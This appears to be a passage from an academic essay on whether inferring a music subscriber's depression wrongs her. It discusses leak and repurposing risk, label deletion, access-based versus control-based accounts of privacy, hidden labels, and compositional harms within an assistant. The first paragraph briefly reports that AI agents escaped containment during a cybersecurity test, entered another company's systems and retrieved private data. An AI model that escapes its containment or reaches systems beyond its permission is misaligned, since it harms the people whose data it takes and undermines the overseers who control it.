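A thief who breaks into a database will often take all of it. If the service has labelled a million listeners, the 18% is therefore closer to an 18% chance of exposing all million at once than to 180,000 separate leaks. The subscriber has also formally accepted some of the risk, because, as Nissenbaum notes, almost all privacy policies let the data pass to a new owner in a takeover. A leak can also happen without a human thief. KC and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an internal cybersecurity test, got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and retrieved a small amount of private information.

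Repurposing is a separate risk, because the label never leaves the company. A new manager might find a column headed "probably depressed" and decide to use it. If the chance of that is 5% a year, it is 40% over ten years, and the chance that the label either gets out or gets used in that time is 51%. On these figures, case 3 is most likely to go wrong by turning into case 2.

### Deleting the label

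If the danger lies in the stored label, the obvious remedy is to delete it. But the label depends only on the subscriber's log and the model, so anyone who has both can produce it again. In the notation of information theory,

$$H(\text{label}\mid\text{log},\text{model})=0$$

which means that, given the log and the model, no uncertainty about the label remains.

How much deletion helps depends on who obtains the data and what they are willing to do. Suppose the 2% yearly chance applies to whatever the service keeps. Suppose also, again using invented fractions, that half of those who obtained both the log and the model would run the model, and that a tenth of those who obtained only the log would have their own model.

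| What the service keeps | What someone who obtains it must do | Chance of exposure over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Log, model and label | read the label | 18% |
| Log and model | run the model | 10% |
| Log only | find or train another model | 2% |
| Label only | read the label | 18% |

Deleting the label therefore gives some protection against outsiders but almost none against the service, which can recompute every label overnight, so the 40% chance of repurposing hardly changes. The new label may be more accurate than the old one, because models improve while the log stays the same. The most useful part of Colorado's exemption may therefore be its limit on what the company does with the underlying data. A service that has no use for the labels also loses nothing by deleting the model, but it needs at least some of the log to recommend songs.

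Case 4 has no label to delete. KC and colleagues distinguish a chatbot's memory feature, whose entries a user can look up and remove, from what a model absorbs into its parameters during training, which may not exist as a separate record that anyone could inspect or erase.

### Whether risk alone is a loss of privacy

If nobody reads or uses the label for ten years, it is unclear whether the subscriber ever lost any privacy. Macnish thinks that people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses their information. He imagines leaving his diary in a café and returning to find it on a stranger's table. If she has kept it shut, he has lost control of the diary but not his privacy. If she has read it and says nothing, he has lost privacy but suffered no other harm. In a third version, he is a public figure, and she has not read the diary but pretends that she has and demands £100,000 for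 her silence. His privacy is intact, but Macnish thinks this is worse for him than if she had read it and said nothing.

On this account, an unread label does not reduce the subscriber's privacy, however likely someone is to read it later. The comparison with the diary is imperfect, because the diarist wrote the secret down himself, whereas the service wrote the label. Macnish also assumes a human reader and leaves open whether access by software counts. If it does, he says, the intelligence agencies violated the privacy of everyone whose data their software searched. By the same reasoning, the service would have invaded the subscriber's privacy when it ran the model, whatever later happened to the label.

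Macnish does not conclude that collecting people's information is harmless. He uses a scheme from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff that separates who decides to take a risk, who benefits from it and who suffers if it goes wrong. While the diary is in its owner's hands, he fills all three roles. Once the stranger has it, she decides and could profit, while he would suffer the harm, so she has a reason to be reckless. Wolff makes the same point about bankers before the crash of 2007–08. The music service is in the stranger's position. It decides whether to keep the label and would profit if it found a use for it, while the subscriber bears the 18% risk.

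In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021) defend the rival view that the right to privacy is a right to control. In their main example, Smith taps the telephone of his neighbour Jones, who is on holiday for months and never uses it. They think Smith has clearly violated Jones's right even though he hears nothing, and that an account based on access cannot explain why.

In their terms, a person loses *negative* control when someone tries to get her information and she cannot prevent it. She loses *republican* control as soon as someone is able to get it, whether or not they try. Only the loss of negative control violates her right, so a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls and never points it at anyone has violated nobody's right. This suggests that the stored label violates the subscriber's right, because the service tried to find out about her mood and she could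 not stop it. Case 4 would not violate her right, because the service was able to find out but did not try.

They also say that when the National Security Agency (NSA) stores people's data, it violates those people's right even if no employee ever looks at the data. This fits badly with their distinction between being able to learn something and attempting to learn it, since holding unread records looks more like an ability. To be consistent, they would have to treat collecting the data as the attempt.

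They agree with Macnish that nobody violated the diarist's right, but their reason is that he himself left the diary behind. The subscriber falls somewhere between the diarist and the neighbour with the tapped telephone. She handed over her log, but the service had to do further work to infer anything about depression from it.

Neither side treats risk alone as a violation. If it were one, the subscriber's privacy would shrink whenever the company's security got worse and recover when the security improved. If the risk wrongs her, it seems to do so by exposing her to danger for someone else's benefit.

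### A label she never hears of

The harms that worry Macnish depend partly on what people believe. He cites Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether the warder is watching, and so behave as if he always is. Citizens who suspect that the state has their emails may likewise stay away from demonstrations. A subscriber who doesn't know she has been labelled feels no such pressure, though her label is as likely to leak as anyone else's. If only the harms people feel counted, a company that hid its labels would do less harm than one that announced them.

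This leaves out a harm of the hidden label, which is that the subscriber can't contest a label she doesn't know about. Suppose she plays slow songs at three in the morning because she is feeding a baby. A doctor who suspected depression would ask, and she would mention the baby. The music service doesn't ask, so the label stays. In the earlier example of a weak test, 134 of the 200 people the service picked out were not depressed, and none of them could have corrected the mistake. The subscriber also can't respond to the label by switching to another service or changing what she plays.

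Secrecy doesn't make an innocent inference wrong. A friend who guesses that a woman is pregnant and says nothing is being tactful, and a listener might be upset to hear that a music company considers her depressed. But secrecy does make an existing wrong worse. If the company is using the label against her, or keeping it for no good reason, she can't correct it or complain because she doesn't know it exists.

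The first of Nissenbaum's three relevant proposals is transparency, which she sums up as "no unpleasant surprises". She says companies should allow inspection of how they derive higher-order data, especially when the result is subject to stricter norms than the source. She does not specify what inspection would involve. The woman with the baby would need to see her own label, because a general notice that the service studies moods would not help her.

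The second is accountability, which includes explaining outcomes in terms that people can act on. The third is the burden of proof, which a company could not meet by saying that it meant no harm. Nissenbaum has little sympathy for companies that plead ignorance of what their data reveal, because some of them are in the business of finding out.

### Inferences that move within one assistant

All three proposals assume that an inspector who looks at a practice can see what is wrong with it. KC and colleagues describe harms that escape this kind of check, which they call compositional. Such a harm meets three conditions:

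1. Each step is lawful by itself.
2. The harm would not have happened without every step.
3. The whole chain carries information out of the setting it came from, against that setting's norms, with a real effect on the person.

They contrast this with cumulative risk, in which each step adds some visible danger that a reviewer could catch. In their everyday example, a person confides something to a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and another guest repeats it to the person's employer. The example is weaker than they need, since most people would say the friend had already let the person down.

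An assistant that handles several parts of someone's life fits the definition better. Suppose an assistant chooses a subscriber's music and also drafts her emails. It infers from her listening that she is feeling low and picks songs to suit her mood, which she likes. A week later she asks it to draft an email to her manager about a deadline, and the draft requests extra time "given how things have been". She sends it without thinking about the phrase, and her manager draws his own conclusion about how she has been. Reviewing the two features separately would miss this, because the music feature only adapts to mood and the user approved the email. The 2% estimate would also leave it out, because it covers only thefts, court orders and sales.

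She would also find it hard to complain. In KC and colleagues' insurance example, the cancer survivor can contest the insurer's decision or ask for an explanation, but either way the insurer can point to answers that the survivor submitted. The subscriber's manager could likewise point to her own email. Although nobody has hidden anything from her, she is no better placed to object than someone who was labelled in secret.

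KC and colleagues propose that systems record the setting in which a piece of information arose and check each later use against it. This could work for a memory made of separate entries, but the numbers in case 4 aren't divided into entries that such a record could be attached to. The example also doesn't show that inference alone does harm, since the chain would have had no effect on her without the manager. KC and colleagues hold that keeping the information needs a legal justification from the start, and that the harm grows more serious as the information can be more easily accessed or inferred outside its original setting.

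### The guess that nobody keeps

The case that an inference cannot wrong anyone is strongest when the service erases its guess after a second. No one learns the guess, so no one gains power over the subscriber by knowing it. Nothing acts on it, and the chance of a leak within that second is negligible. Even accounts that locate the wrong in a belief are hard to apply here, because it is unclear who holds the belief.

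The Inference Principle that Mainz defends offers a general argument for this. Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals that his kidneys are not working properly. Surely Tom is allowed to draw that conclusion, even if Smith would rather he didn't. The reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's theory of property, which holds that a distribution is just if it arises from a just one by just steps. If the service obtained the log and the questionnaires fairly and then did some arithmetic, it is hard to see which step could have been wrong.

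The tapped telephone example shows that an attempt to learn something can wrong a person even when it yields nothing. Mainz, who helped devise the example, can accept this, because Jones never let Smith listen to his calls, whereas the subscriber sent the service her log. Mainz says that sending the log waived her right over what the service could work out from it, because someone who waives a right over one piece of information also waives it over whatever follows from that information. This is fairly persuasive for dialysis, since Smith could have looked up what it implies. Mainz holds that the type of inference makes no difference, but it is harder to believe that the subscriber waived her right, since she had no way to find out what her songs suggest.

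The ease of recomputing a label also helps defend a guess that has been erased. After the erasure, the service has the same log and the same ability to produce the label as it had before it ran the model. If there is something wrong with having these, the guess did not create the problem. A company might not welcome this defence, because it moves the complaint to the log and the model, which the company wants to keep.

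The example is also rather artificial. Companies don't pay to run a model on every listener and discard the results for no reason. A service that did so would probably be testing the model before putting it to use, and the reasons from case 2 would then begin to apply. Mainz is also willing to concede that companies obtained much of the information behind real inferences illegitimately, in which case the Inference Principle offers no defence even for a guess kept for only a second.
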